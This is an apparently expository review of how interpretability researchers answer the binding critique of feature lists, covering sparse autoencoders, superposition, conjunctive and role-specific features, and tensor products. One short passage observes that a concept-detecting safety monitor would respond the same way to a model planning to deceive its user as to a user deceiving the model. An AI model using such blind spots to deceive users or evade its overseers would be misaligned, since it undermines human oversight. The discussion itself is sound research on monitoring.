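# Replies to the binding critique of feature-based interpretability

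## The binding critique and what a reply must show

Researchers in feature-based interpretability try to explain what happens inside a neural network by describing its internal state as a list of active features, which are properties the network represents, such as "duck", "red" or "text in Arabic". The binding critique is that a plain list of features leaves out binding, the representation of which properties belong to which thing, or which thing fills which role in a relation. For example, "the duck is on the capybara" and "the capybara is on the duck" involve the same two animals and the same relation, so both give the same list.

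The worry is much older than the methods it now concerns. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) traces a simple form of it to the neural network pioneer Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. Neuroscientists later debated it as a puzzle about the brain, where different groups of cells respond to colour, shape and motion. It returned in a new form when researchers began to extract millions of features from language models.

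### Activations, features and the tools for finding them

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called an activation. Researchers treat an activation of n numbers as a vector, a point in a space of n dimensions. Most large language models are transformers, networks that cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. As Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, it holds little more than the token's identity at the first layer, and after the last layer a fixed matrix turns it into scores for the possible next tokens. Attention heads, components inside the layers, carry information from one token's vector to another's.

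The usual assumption about features is geometric. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat a feature as a direction in activation space, and point to a well-known pattern in the vectors that stand for single words: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen", as if the space had one direction for gender and another for royalty. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the assumption as a sum:

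x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Here x is the activation, each v is a unit vector that represents one of m features, and each a is the strength of that feature. Most strengths are zero at any moment, which researchers call sparsity. The feature list of x contains only the features with nonzero strength and those strengths.

To read off one strength, say a₁, one takes the inner product of x with v₁, which measures how far x extends in that direction. The result is a₁ plus an error term for every other active feature. The second feature's error term, for example, is a₂ times the inner product of v₂ and v₁. The errors are zero if the directions are exactly perpendicular, and small if the directions are nearly perpendicular and few features are active.

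This tolerance matters because a space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions but for a great many nearly perpendicular ones. A network can use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small networks that had to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network represented only the two most important. When they were rarely active, it stored extra features in overlapping directions, which caused some interference. Superposition required a nonlinear output step, which can cut off small errors. A purely linear version of the network never represented more features than it had dimensions.

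If large models do the same, their features will not line up with individual neurons, and researchers have to search for the directions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active units of a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes a strength for each unit and sets the weak ones to zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining strength by that unit's direction and adds up the results, plus a constant, which gives the formula above with learned parts. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) usefully distinguish a feature, which is a concept the model really works with, from a latent, which is a learned direction that may or may not capture a feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes this kind of dictionary learning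 as the most popular unsupervised method for decomposing activations, and also lists substantial practical and conceptual limits.

Linear probes and activation patching also come up throughout the debate. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on labelled examples to read one chosen property from activations. It shows that the activations contain the information, though the network may not use it. In activation patching, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) define it in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, one overwrites some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observes how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, gives an example with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation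 at one layer and token position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts.

### Why a sum loses the relation

Wattenberg and Viégas apply the formula to a scene with a duck and a capybara. Adding a duck vector d to a capybara vector c gives a reasonable description of a scene that contains both. But addition is commutative, so d + c and c + d are the same vector, and a duck perched on a capybara gets the same representation as a capybara perched on a duck. Adding a third vector p for "perched on" does not help, because d + p + c equals c + p + d. More dimensions do not help either. Even if the directions were perfectly perpendicular and every strength could be read without error, the sum would not show which animal is on top. In that respect binding is a separate problem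 from superposition in the modern sense, even though the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg named it the "superposition catastrophe" in 1986.

If the strengths also encoded the order, say with a larger a for whichever animal is on top, the duck's strength would depend on both how clearly the duck is present and where it is. Nobody reading the list could separate the two.

The same thing happens with properties and objects. A picture of a red circle and a blue square gives the same list of four features as a picture of a blue circle and a red square. (Greff and colleagues use a red apple and a green pear.) *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates what the list contains from what it lacks. Its feature code has one entry for each feature, which is 1 if the feature occurs anywhere in the scene. Its object code has one entry for each possible object.

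| Scene | red | blue | circle | square | red circle | red square | blue circle | blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle and blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue circle and red square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first four columns agree and the last four do not. The object code determines the feature code, but not the other way round. With two colours and two shapes, seven different sets of objects produce the row of four ones: the two in the table, four sets of three objects, and the set of all four. This number grows very fast as colours and shapes are added. In one of the datasets that Huang and colleagues built, knowing that all seven colours and all seven shapes are present leaves 47.73 bits of uncertainty about the objects, equivalent to a choice among about 230 trillion equally likely scenes.

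The critique of feature lists is compatible with a network keeping the duck and the capybara straight. The objection is that a list of single-concept features won't show the network doing so. Greff and colleagues made the stronger claim in 2020 that networks fail to bind, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had argued in 1988 that neural networks are intrinsically limited in handling directed relations.

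Huang and colleagues have evidence that binding information can be recovered from a model's internal vectors. They studied vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and keep a vector for each patch and one summary vector for the whole image. Each test image held 18 objects drawn from 8 colours and 8 shapes. The researchers measured how much a probe could recover of the information about which objects were present, beyond what the colours and shapes alone determine. The probe recovered 94.1% of this information from the patch vectors of the model DINOv2-Large and 42.4% from its summary vector.

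A linear probe, which only weighs and adds activation values, can read almost none of the binding information in the summary vector. It removed about 70% of the baseline error in identifying colours and shapes, but recovered only 0.8% of the information about which colour went with which shape. A quadratic probe, which can also multiply pairs of values, recovered 37.9% of that information.

A language experiment is closer to the duck and capybara case. Gurnee and colleagues built the Jacobian lens, a readout that turns an activation into a short ranked list of words the model is disposed to say. They noted that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" leaves open how those concepts are related. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the part of the activation that produces such lists encodes who acts on whom. For each of three models, they wrote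 2,400 sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, varying the roles, word order and grammatical construction, and trained linear probes to identify who was acting. At the last token of the sentence, where chance is 0.50, probes on the full residual stream scored 0.975 to 0.989. Probes on the part built from the 16 strongest word directions scored 0.573 to 0.587, slightly worse than probes on a random slice of the same size.

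Those near-perfect scores hold only for noun pairs the probe had seen in training. When Dawlah and colleagues held out one pair entirely, accuracy at that position fell to 0.283, even on the full residual stream. They attribute this below-chance result to the probing setup. Even so, the experiment shows that role information is present but does not isolate a direction for "the one who acts" that works for any noun.

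The gap matters in practice because some researchers hope to use feature lists for safety. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024), an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, describes a strong view on which a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model, and a safety strategy of checking whether each feature is safe. Dawlah and colleagues give a case that is difficult for this strategy. A model planning to deceive its user and a user planning to deceive the model both involve the concepts model, user, plan and deceive. A monitor that detects only these concepts will respond in much the same way to both, though only the first is a reason for concern about the model.

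### What a reply must show

The critique applies to lists whose entries are single concepts, and as Huang and colleagues remark, what counts as a feature or an object depends on the chosen level of description. Some replies use this freedom to include relations in the list. They propose either a conjunctive feature for a whole combination, such as "duck on capybara", or role-specific features, such as "duck as the one on top". Role-specific features would give one concept several directions, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. Other replies look beyond the single vector, to token positions, to identifiers (shared vectors that mark two tokens as belonging together), or to features of token pairs that explain where attention goes. The last reply is that relations are found in circuits, the computations that connect features, and that the list never needed to include them.

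Four questions apply to all of these.

1. Does the list differ when the relation differs?
2. Does the number of features stay manageable, and do they cover combinations that are new to the network?
3. Does the model use these features?
4. Can researchers find them with present methods, without knowing in advance what to look for?

A difference between two lists of active latents is weak evidence, because lists change for many reasons. Bolik and colleagues fed models short sentences such as "This is a shovel" and then added up to five adjectives. If latents behaved like independent properties, "yellow shovel" would keep the latents for "shovel" and gain some for "yellow". Wide enough sparse autoencoders came close to that in artificial data with known features. In real language models, between 20% and 60% of the latents active on the noun typically switched off, and the share rose as adjectives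 were added. A duck scene and its reverse could easily yield different lists in the same uninformative way. The difference counts only if it follows the relation across different pairs of animals and a person can work out from the list which animal is on top.

A dictionary could also easily pass the test of difference by giving each combination its own latent. Smith considers a network that represents three colours and three shapes with six features. A dictionary with spare capacity might instead learn nine latents, one for each coloured shape. With a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, the choice is between 200 features and 10,000 latents, and a relation between ordered pairs of a thousand animals would take roughly a million. At the extreme, as Smith notes with credit to Leo Gao, an autoencoder could learn one latent for each data point, which would distinguish them all without explaining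 anything. Accounting for new combinations is harder. People can understand a sentence about two animals they have never imagined together, and language models often can too. A latent that exists only because its combination appeared in the training data doesn't explain this ability.

The third question is whether the network uses the binding information that researchers can read from it. Huang and colleagues say that their probes measure decodable binding information, which the model may or may not use. Dawlah and colleagues found that a model can also depend on activations in which probes detect no binding. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, one of their three models, probes on the part of the activation spanned by the ten most active word directions at the noun did no better than chance at finding its role, but deleting those directions cut the model's accuracy on who did what from 0.990 to 0.740. Deleting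 the same number of random directions had almost no effect. The other two models showed no damage specific to binding. Probe accuracy, high or low, therefore cannot establish whether the model uses the information, so a reply needs interventions. For the duck, the natural intervention is to patch the proposed feature from one scene into the other and see whether the model's answer to "which animal is on top?" flips.

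A probe can test for "duck as the one on top" only after somebody has thought of that feature and collected labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to remove that need, but the evidence on how well they do so is discouraging. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports experiments on data with planted features, in which the directions that sparse autoencoders learned were substantially wrong. Linear probes trained on the true labels also did badly as superposition grew, scoring below 0.1 at 10,000 features, where 1 is a perfect match to the true values. An algorithm that was given the true directions and searched for the best sparse combination for each input scored at least 0.83 at every size, including on unfamiliar combinations, so the information survives in the activations and the hard part is learning the directions. In real models, the true directions are unknown. *Feature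 Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, finds no uniquely supported choice for how many latents a dictionary should have, and lists as an open problem whether dictionary learning on real activations recovers the model's own directions at all. A reply that rests on a set of latents therefore has to address the possibility that they show how the autoencoder happened to divide up the activations rather than how the network binds.

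## A feature for every combination

The simplest reply to the binding critique is to include conjunctive features, which represent combinations of properties. If a network has a feature for each combination of colour and shape, a red circle beside a blue square activates "red circle" and "blue square", while a blue circle beside a red square activates "blue circle" and "red square". The lists of active features differ, so a reader can see which colour belongs to which shape.

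The obvious objection is that there are far more combinations of colour and shape than there are colours and shapes. How much this matters depends on how the network stores the combinations.

### Three codes for a coloured shape

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) revisits examples that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe published in 1989. In each example, a group of neurons that are either on or off has to represent shapes of various colours.

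The local code has one neuron for each pair of a colour and a shape, such as one for red circles and another for red squares. The compositional code, which Thorpe called semi-local, has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, so a red circle activates the "red" and "circle" neurons. The dense code gives every coloured shape its own pattern across all the neurons. Four neurons, each either on or off, have 16 possible patterns, enough for 16 coloured shapes.

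All three codes work for a single object, but only the local code works for a set of objects. To represent a red circle and a blue square, the local code switches on two neurons, a combination that no other pair of objects would produce. The compositional code switches on "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", as it would for a blue circle and a red square. In the dense code, if the pattern for a red circle is 0011 and the pattern for a blue square is 0101, switching on both gives 0111, which may already stand for a third coloured shape.

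Olah notes a related advantage of the local code. A neuron in the next layer can fire for black circles and white triangles but stay silent for black triangles and white circles. No neuron can do this from the compositional code if it just compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. The sums for a black circle and a white triangle add up to the same total as the sums for a black triangle and a white circle, because each pair uses the weights for black, white, circle and triangle once. So if both sums in the first pair are above the threshold, at least one in the second pair must be too.

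A linear probe trained to detect "red" would succeed on the local code by adding up all the neurons for red things, though Olah remarks that it would be odd to say this code has a "red" feature. A successful probe for "red" therefore does not show whether the network stores colours separately or only as parts of combinations.

The compositional code and the dense code both save neurons, but Olah argues that they compete for the same activation patterns, which a network can use to let features combine or to represent more features. A group of m on-off neurons has 2ᵐ patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they produce 2ⁿ states, and each state needs its own pattern, so n can be no larger than m. If only one feature is ever active at a time, there are just n states, and m neurons can store up to 2ᵐ features. This second strategy is superposition, and reading the features back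 takes a nonlinear step.

Superposition depends on sparsity because mixtures are possible when only a few features combine at a time. Most patterns then go unused and can represent something else.

The same trade-off applies to conjunctive features, because a scene usually contains more than one object. If a scene can contain any set of 64 coloured shapes, there are 2⁶⁴ possible scenes, and telling them apart takes at least 64 neurons. If a scene never contains more than two, there are only 2,081 (one empty, 64 with one object and 2,016 with two), and 12 neurons are enough to give each a distinct pattern. So a network can store conjunctive features in few neurons if few of the features are active at once, but it needs more neurons as scenes get more crowded.

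### Counting the combinations

With eight colours and eight shapes, there are 8 + 8 = 16 separate features and 8 × 8 = 64 conjunctive features, which is still a manageable number. But objects have more than two attributes. The table gives the counts when each attribute has eight possible values, and the number of features needed to cover only pairs of values, such as "red and large".

| Attributes | One feature per value | One per pair of values | One per full combination |
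|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 64 | 64 |
| 3 | 24 | 192 | 512 |
| 4 | 32 | 384 | 4,096 |
| 6 | 48 | 960 | 262,144 |

Relations make this worse. If both objects have six attributes, a feature for "this object is left of that one" would need about 69 billion versions. Wattenberg and Viégas describe the same growth for binding by outer products, as in tensor product representations, where m features produce m² potential ones.

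Storage may be the smaller part of the problem. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* uses compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to estimate how many dimensions are needed. For a million features with 100 active at a time, about 920 dimensions are enough if the features are read nonlinearly, but about 20,000 are needed if they are read linearly. A typical transformer vector has 4,096 dimensions. By that estimate, a language model's activations could hold a few hundred thousand conjunctive features, although a linear probe could not read all of them accurately.

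The larger problem is learning and interpreting the features. Each conjunctive feature needs its own examples in the training data and its own explanation, and in a pure local code nothing that the network or the researcher learns about red circles carries over to red squares.

Covering only pairs of values takes 960 features instead of 262,144. Pairs are enough for scenes with exactly two objects, since knowing that red goes with circle and with large is enough to work out which circle is large. With more objects, pairs can be ambiguous. Suppose each object is red or blue, a circle or a square, and large or small. One scene holds a large red circle, a small red square, a small blue circle and a large blue square. Another holds the four remaining kinds of object. Every pair of values, such as "red and small" or "blue and circle", occurs in both scenes, so both have the same pair features.

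### Units that cover several combinations

The counting argument assumes that each conjunctive feature stands for exactly one combination. O'Reilly and Busby (2001) rejected that assumption in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*. They were arguing against the then-popular view that the brain binds features by timing, with the neurons for "red" and "triangle" firing at the same time. They proposed instead that each unit responds to several combinations, which they called coarse coding.

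The smallest example has three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (square, circle and triangle). Six units each represent one colour or one shape. A seventh unit fires if the scene contains a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle. There are 18 scenes made of two objects that differ in both colour and shape, and the seven units give each of them a different pattern. For example, a red circle with a green square switches the seventh unit on, while a red square with a green circle leaves it off. The local code, which has one unit for each combination of colour and shape, would need nine units.

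One extra unit is enough only because the example is small. The unit can respond to at most one shape per colour and one colour per shape, because otherwise it would fire for both versions of some scene. With four colours and four shapes, there will be two colours and two shapes whose combinations never make it fire, so it cannot distinguish the two scenes made from them. O'Reilly and Busby expect a realistic system to have a larger number of partly redundant units.

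They then tested whether a network would learn such units by itself. The network saw two objects in the same row or column of a four-by-four grid. Each object was a pair of active features out of eight, so there were 28 possible objects. The network had to answer questions about what was at a given location, where a given object was, and whether it was left of, right of, above or below the other one. This required the 200 hidden units to keep each object's features together and tie them to a place and a relation. With 26 of the objects in use, there were 62,400 possible inputs.

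The network learned the task. Many hidden units responded to partial combinations of object, location and relation, while others responded to locations regardless of the object, or to object features regardless of the location. After training on about a quarter of the possible inputs, the network was about 95% correct on familiar objects in locations where it had not seen them. After training on about a tenth, it was about 80% correct. Performance was similar on the two objects it had never seen, which were new pairings of familiar features, except that the error stopped falling at about 15% however much training the network received. O'Reilly and Busby's learning algorithm, which had built-in competition between units and a rule that strengthens connections between units active together, generalised about twice as well as a comparable algorithm without them.

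This is good evidence that a network can bind by partial combinations without a unit for each combination, and can extend the scheme to some new cases. The scheme is less helpful for interpreting the network through a list of features. A unit that means "red circle, green square or blue triangle" is readable in a world of nine objects, but O'Reilly and Busby concede that such codes are hard to understand in general, and describe a unit's content as an amalgam of input features. They also say that the scheme cannot solve the brain's binding problems alone, and that the brain needs selective attention to process one object at a time.

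### Combination latents in real dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders trained on language models do produce latents that look conjunctive. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders of increasing size on a one-layer transformer and were surprised by how many latents responded to one word in one kind of text. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematics or physics. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that the catalogue has no latent for English prepositions in general, though it has one for prepositions in scientific and statistical writing and another for prepositions in writing about poetry.

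Bricken and colleagues also found that one latent in a small dictionary can split into several more specific latents in a larger one, which they called feature splitting. With 512 latents, one responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 4,096 latents there were three, for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384 there were many more. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise.

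Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries approach a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that do not break down further. They compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for GPT-2 Small, and two dictionaries for the larger model Gemma 2 2B, by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction because they captured something the smaller dictionary had missed. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary of 768 had nothing close to it. Other latents made the reconstruction worse because they repeated what was already there. Several of these resembled two or more latents in the smaller dictionary, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue"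 and "square".

To test whether such latents can be broken into simpler parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first one's 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE described each direction with about four of its 2,304 units. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein into science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A language model shown only the descriptions of the parts chose the right latent out of five 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size. Leask and colleagues conclude that larger dictionaries often contain compositions of simpler latents, and that no single size gives the right list of features. They studied only two models and no very large dictionaries.

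Most of these latents have little to do with binding in the critique's sense. A latent for "the" in a physics text combines a word with its context, but that token position has only one word and one context, so the two cannot be mismatched. The critique concerns vectors that have to represent two objects at once.

### The network's code or the autoencoder's preference

An autoencoder can produce combination latents even when the network has no combination features, because training penalises activity as well as reconstruction errors. The activity penalty usually adds up the strengths of the active latents or counts them. Suppose the network represents "red" and "circle" by two perpendicular directions of length 1, both with strength 1. If the penalty adds up strengths, an autoencoder with a latent for each has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. An autoencoder with one latent pointing halfway between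 them reconstructs the same vector with strength √2, about 1.41. If the penalty counts latents, it falls from two to one. Training therefore favours merging features that often occur together, provided the autoencoder has latents to spare.

Researchers have produced this effect in toy networks. In one experiment, every input combined one of two "colours" with one of two "shapes", and the autoencoders almost always learned the four pairs instead of the four single features. A fair objection is that when features always come in pairs, the pairs describe the data as well as anything else, and nothing in the data indicates which features the experimenter had in mind. But even when three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature, many autoencoders did not learn the single features, though more did than before.

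Merged latents of this kind cannot answer the binding critique. An autoencoder's output depends only on the activation it receives. If the network simply adds up its separate features, a scene and its colour-swapped version give the same vector, so any autoencoder will activate the same latents for both. The merged "red circle" and "blue square" latents add up to the same vector as the merged "red square" and "blue circle" latents. The autoencoder may activate one of these pairs, but which one does not depend on the scene. A combination latent carries binding information only if the network adds something for the combination beyond the sum of its parts.

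Leask and colleagues' decomposition shows how hard this is to check. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the latents' directions. The remaining 44.53% could include something specific to the combinations, but it could also be variance that four units per latent are too few to capture. For binding, the useful experiment would be to remove the parts from a latent's direction and test whether the remainder distinguishes a scene from its swapped version. Huang and colleagues' measurements on vision transformers suggest that activations differ between such scenes in some networks.

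Bricken and colleagues considered this question for "the" in physics text. They allowed that their penalty might push too hard towards sparsity, and that better methods would then recover separate latents for the word and the subject. But they thought the network probably does use a local code to some extent. If the network had separate features for "the" and for physics, its score for each possible next word would be the sum of a boost for words that follow "the" and a boost for words common in physics. A sum cannot give extra weight to words that are likely only when both conditions hold, for the same reason that a neuron reading the compositional code cannot pick out black circles and white triangles.

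The latents' effects on the output fit this account. A general latent for "the" in mathematical text raises the scores of words like "denominator" and "theorem". Among its more specific successors, one for machine learning raises the scores of "dataset" and "classifier", and one for gravitation and field theory raises those of "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". The autoencoder had no access to these effects during training, so Bricken and colleagues argue that they must reflect the model. When they shuffled the transformer's weights and trained a dictionary on the result, it contained many single-word latents but few others that they could interpret.

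Later experiments point more towards the penalty. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes training an autoencoder together with a second one, with another penalty for latents whose directions the second can rebuild from a few parts. The resulting latents occur together less often and score better on automated tests of interpretability, which suggests that some blending comes from the usual training objective. The evidence is inconclusive because this added penalty could also remove conjunctive features that the network really has.

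Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue more broadly in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that dictionaries converge on simple parts. In their example, someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and has room for very few words might invent the word "sidewalktree", but would then need another word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own. Anyone who has to describe varied situations briefly is better off with "sidewalk" and "tree". Their theory predicts that larger dictionaries keep the common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones.

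Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary. Some latents split as the dictionary grew, then returned at larger sizes. A latent for the prefix "a", for example, split into latents for longer prefixes such as "ab" and "as" before returning. This temporary loss disappeared when the smaller autoencoders could use as many active latents as the largest. Peng and colleagues conclude that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on how many latents can be active at once.

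This is the best evidence against Leask and colleagues' pessimism, though it comes from embedding models and from latents that match across dictionaries, and the other 30% did not match. It is also a problem for the present reply, because if dictionaries with enough room and a looser limit return to "red" and "circle", they give a cleaner list of the kind the binding critique is about.

Bolik and colleagues found that adding adjectives to a noun switched off many of the noun's latents. Replacement by latents for the more specific combinations does not fully explain this instability either. If it did, the Matryoshka autoencoder, which is designed to reduce such replacement, should have lost noticeably fewer latents, but it showed much the same pattern as the others.

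### Rare and new combinations

Even if a network has conjunctive features, a researcher may be unable to find most of them. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture". Features for "inspiring" and for "architecture" might each be common enough for an autoencoder to learn, while the combination is too rare. If each occurred independently in one sentence in 10,000, they would occur together in one sentence in 100 million. According to Peng and colleagues, dictionaries recover the most common features first. Because a combination can never be more common than its parts, conjunctive features would come late, and the dictionary might be full before it reached them.

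Combinations that never occurred in the autoencoder's training data are harder still, because no latent can exist for them. The autoencoder would have to describe them with latents it learned from other combinations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* tests how well it does this on data with planted features. The simplest version has three features, two of which are active at a time. The training data pairs the first with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. The test data consists of that missing pair, and the task is to tell whether the first feature is strongly active. Because the first feature never appears without the second during training, a method can do well there by tracking the second, but it will fail on the test.

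The algorithm given the true directions reached about 97% accuracy on new combinations at every size tested. Without them, a classical method that alternates between learning directions and finding sparse descriptions reached 92% when there were at most 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size.

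In a test with 100 features, the classical method went from poor to nearly perfect recovery of the features once it had about 1,000 training examples, while the autoencoders did worse than the probe no matter how many examples they were trained on. Replacing the autoencoder's encoder with a search for the best sparse description helped little, because the search still had to use the directions the autoencoder had learned. The classical method also learned poor directions when there were thousands of features.

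These failures occurred on data made by adding separate features together, which should be the easy case. If autoencoders overfit to their training combinations even there, their combination latents are a weak basis for explaining how a model understands a duck on a capybara the first time it reads about one. How badly this affects dictionaries for real language models is still unknown. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, who ran these experiments, found that the classical method slightly outperformed an autoencoder on eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, averaging 95.8% to the autoencoder's 94.6%. But those tasks use familiar combinations, and no public benchmark yet withholds chosen combinations of concepts in natural text.

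## A feature for every word in every role

Another reply is that the network has role-specific features, each of which represents one participant and its place in the relation. A duck perched on a capybara activates "duck as the one on top" and "capybara as the one underneath". The reversed scene activates "capybara as the one on top" and "duck as the one underneath", so the two lists differ. Representing a thousand animals in two places takes 2,000 of these features, while a separate feature for every ordered pair would take about a million. Role-specific features also cover combinations that never occurred in training. For example, a network that has learned about ducks on top of things and capybaras underneath things already has both features it needs to represent a duck on a capybara.

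### A separate matrix for each role

Wattenberg and Viégas describe a simple way for a network to produce such features. Let x be the vector for the animal on top and y the vector for the animal underneath. Instead of just adding them, which loses the order, the network can first multiply each vector by its own fixed matrix:

r = Ax + By

This is additive matrix binding. Because A and B are different, swapping x and y almost always changes r. For example, let the duck be (1, 0) and the capybara (0, 1). Let A copy a vector into the first two places of a four-number list, and let B copy it into the last two. Then r is (1, 0, 0, 1) when the duck is on top and (0, 1, 1, 0) when the capybara is on top.

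A network does not have to reserve separate places for each role. In Wattenberg and Viégas's version, A and B are random orthogonal matrices, which turn vectors without changing their length, and both results share the same n dimensions. In a high-dimensional space, two random turns of the same vector nearly always end up close to perpendicular. If x is a sum of features with strengths a and y is a sum of the same features with strengths b, then

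r = a₁Av₁ + … + aₘAvₘ + b₁Bv₁ + … + bₘBvₘ

This is the same kind of sum that defines a feature list, with 2m directions instead of m. The inner product of r with A times the duck direction gives the strength of "duck on top", and the inner product with B times the duck direction gives the strength of "duck underneath". Interference increases because twice as many directions share the space. Longer structures add more directions for each additional place.

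Attention does something similar. A head reads the vector at one token, multiplies it by a matrix and adds the result to the vector at another token. If a head at "capybara" attends to "duck", it adds a transformed copy of the "duck" vector to the "capybara" vector. Wattenberg and Viégas point out three differences from the idealised scheme. Transformer layers include nonlinear steps. Each head's matrix has low rank, so it transmits only some of the directions in a vector. And nothing guarantees that the matrices of different heads map the same vector to nearly perpendicular directions.

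### One concept, several directions

Wattenberg and Viégas work out what a sparse autoencoder would find in a network that binds this way. They take x and y to be independent sparse sums of the same m features, v₁ to vₘ, and give the autoencoder many vectors of the form x + Ay. The autoencoder can decompose each vector into a sparse sum of 2m unrelated directions, so a capable one should learn both v₁ to vₘ and Av₁ to Avₘ. The duplicates, Av₁ to Avₘ, are the echo features. A structure with three places would produce three features for each concept.

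Echo features would help answer the binding critique, because a dictionary trained without labels could then contain "duck on top" and "duck underneath". But these would be two separate entries, with no sign that both concern ducks. Anyone who knew the matrix A could pair up the whole dictionary at once, since A turns every feature in one role into its counterpart in the other. Wattenberg and Viégas regard it as an open question whether real networks have echo features, and they propose searching for such a matrix as a test.

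Echoes could also make it harder to steer a model with features. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a transformer layer that adds information about the previous token to each token's vector, so that tᵢ becomes tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁. Let v be the direction for toxic content before this layer. After it, toxicity shows up along v if the current token is toxic and along Av if the previous one was.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the last token of each prompt, which is often a harmless function word. Any toxicity there comes from the previous token, so the probe learns Av, and it may predict toxic output well. But the next word may depend more on the toxicity of the current token. If so, subtracting Av from the activations would do little to reduce toxic output. The best intervention would subtract both v and Av, in different amounts.

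Wattenberg and Viégas call this a predict/control discrepancy, because the direction that best predicts a behaviour differs from the one that best controls it. They cite several reports of such gaps in real systems. The gaps are weak evidence for echo features, because a probe can also pick up a correlated property that the model never uses.

### Tensor products

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a more explicit scheme, the tensor product representation. Each filler and each role has a vector. The outer product of the two vectors binds a filler to its role. This product is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the filler's i-th number times the role's j-th number. The sum of the tables for all the pairs represents the whole structure.

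Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, illustrate this with the sequence 2, 1, 7, which a plain list of digits cannot distinguish from 2, 7, 1. The fillers are the digits and the roles are the positions:

T = f(2) ⊗ r(first) + f(1) ⊗ r(second) + f(7) ⊗ r(third)

The symbol ⊗ stands for the outer product. In a made-up example, the digits 2, 1 and 7 are the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the three roles, in order, are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The table for 2, 1, 7 then has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), while the table for 2, 7, 1 has the rows (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1).

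Unbinding means recovering the filler of a role. It requires a vector u whose inner product is 1 with the chosen role's vector and 0 with every other role vector. For the second position, u is (0, 1, 0). Multiplying the table for 2, 1, 7 by u gives (0, 1), which represents the digit 1. For the first position, u is (1, −1, 0), and the product is (1, 0), which represents the digit 2. Such vectors exist if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, which requires at least as many dimensions as there are roles.

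The outer product of two vectors of n numbers each has n² entries, far too many for a network's activation. Zhang and McCoy therefore write the entries as one long vector, multiply it by a matrix W that shrinks it to the activation's size, and add a constant vector b.

For any fixed role, these steps are all linear in the filler, so together they multiply the filler's vector by one matrix. A tensor product with a fixed set of roles is therefore additive matrix binding with one matrix per role. It adds the claim that role-specific directions, such as "actor as subject" and "actor as object", are transformed versions of one "actor" vector.

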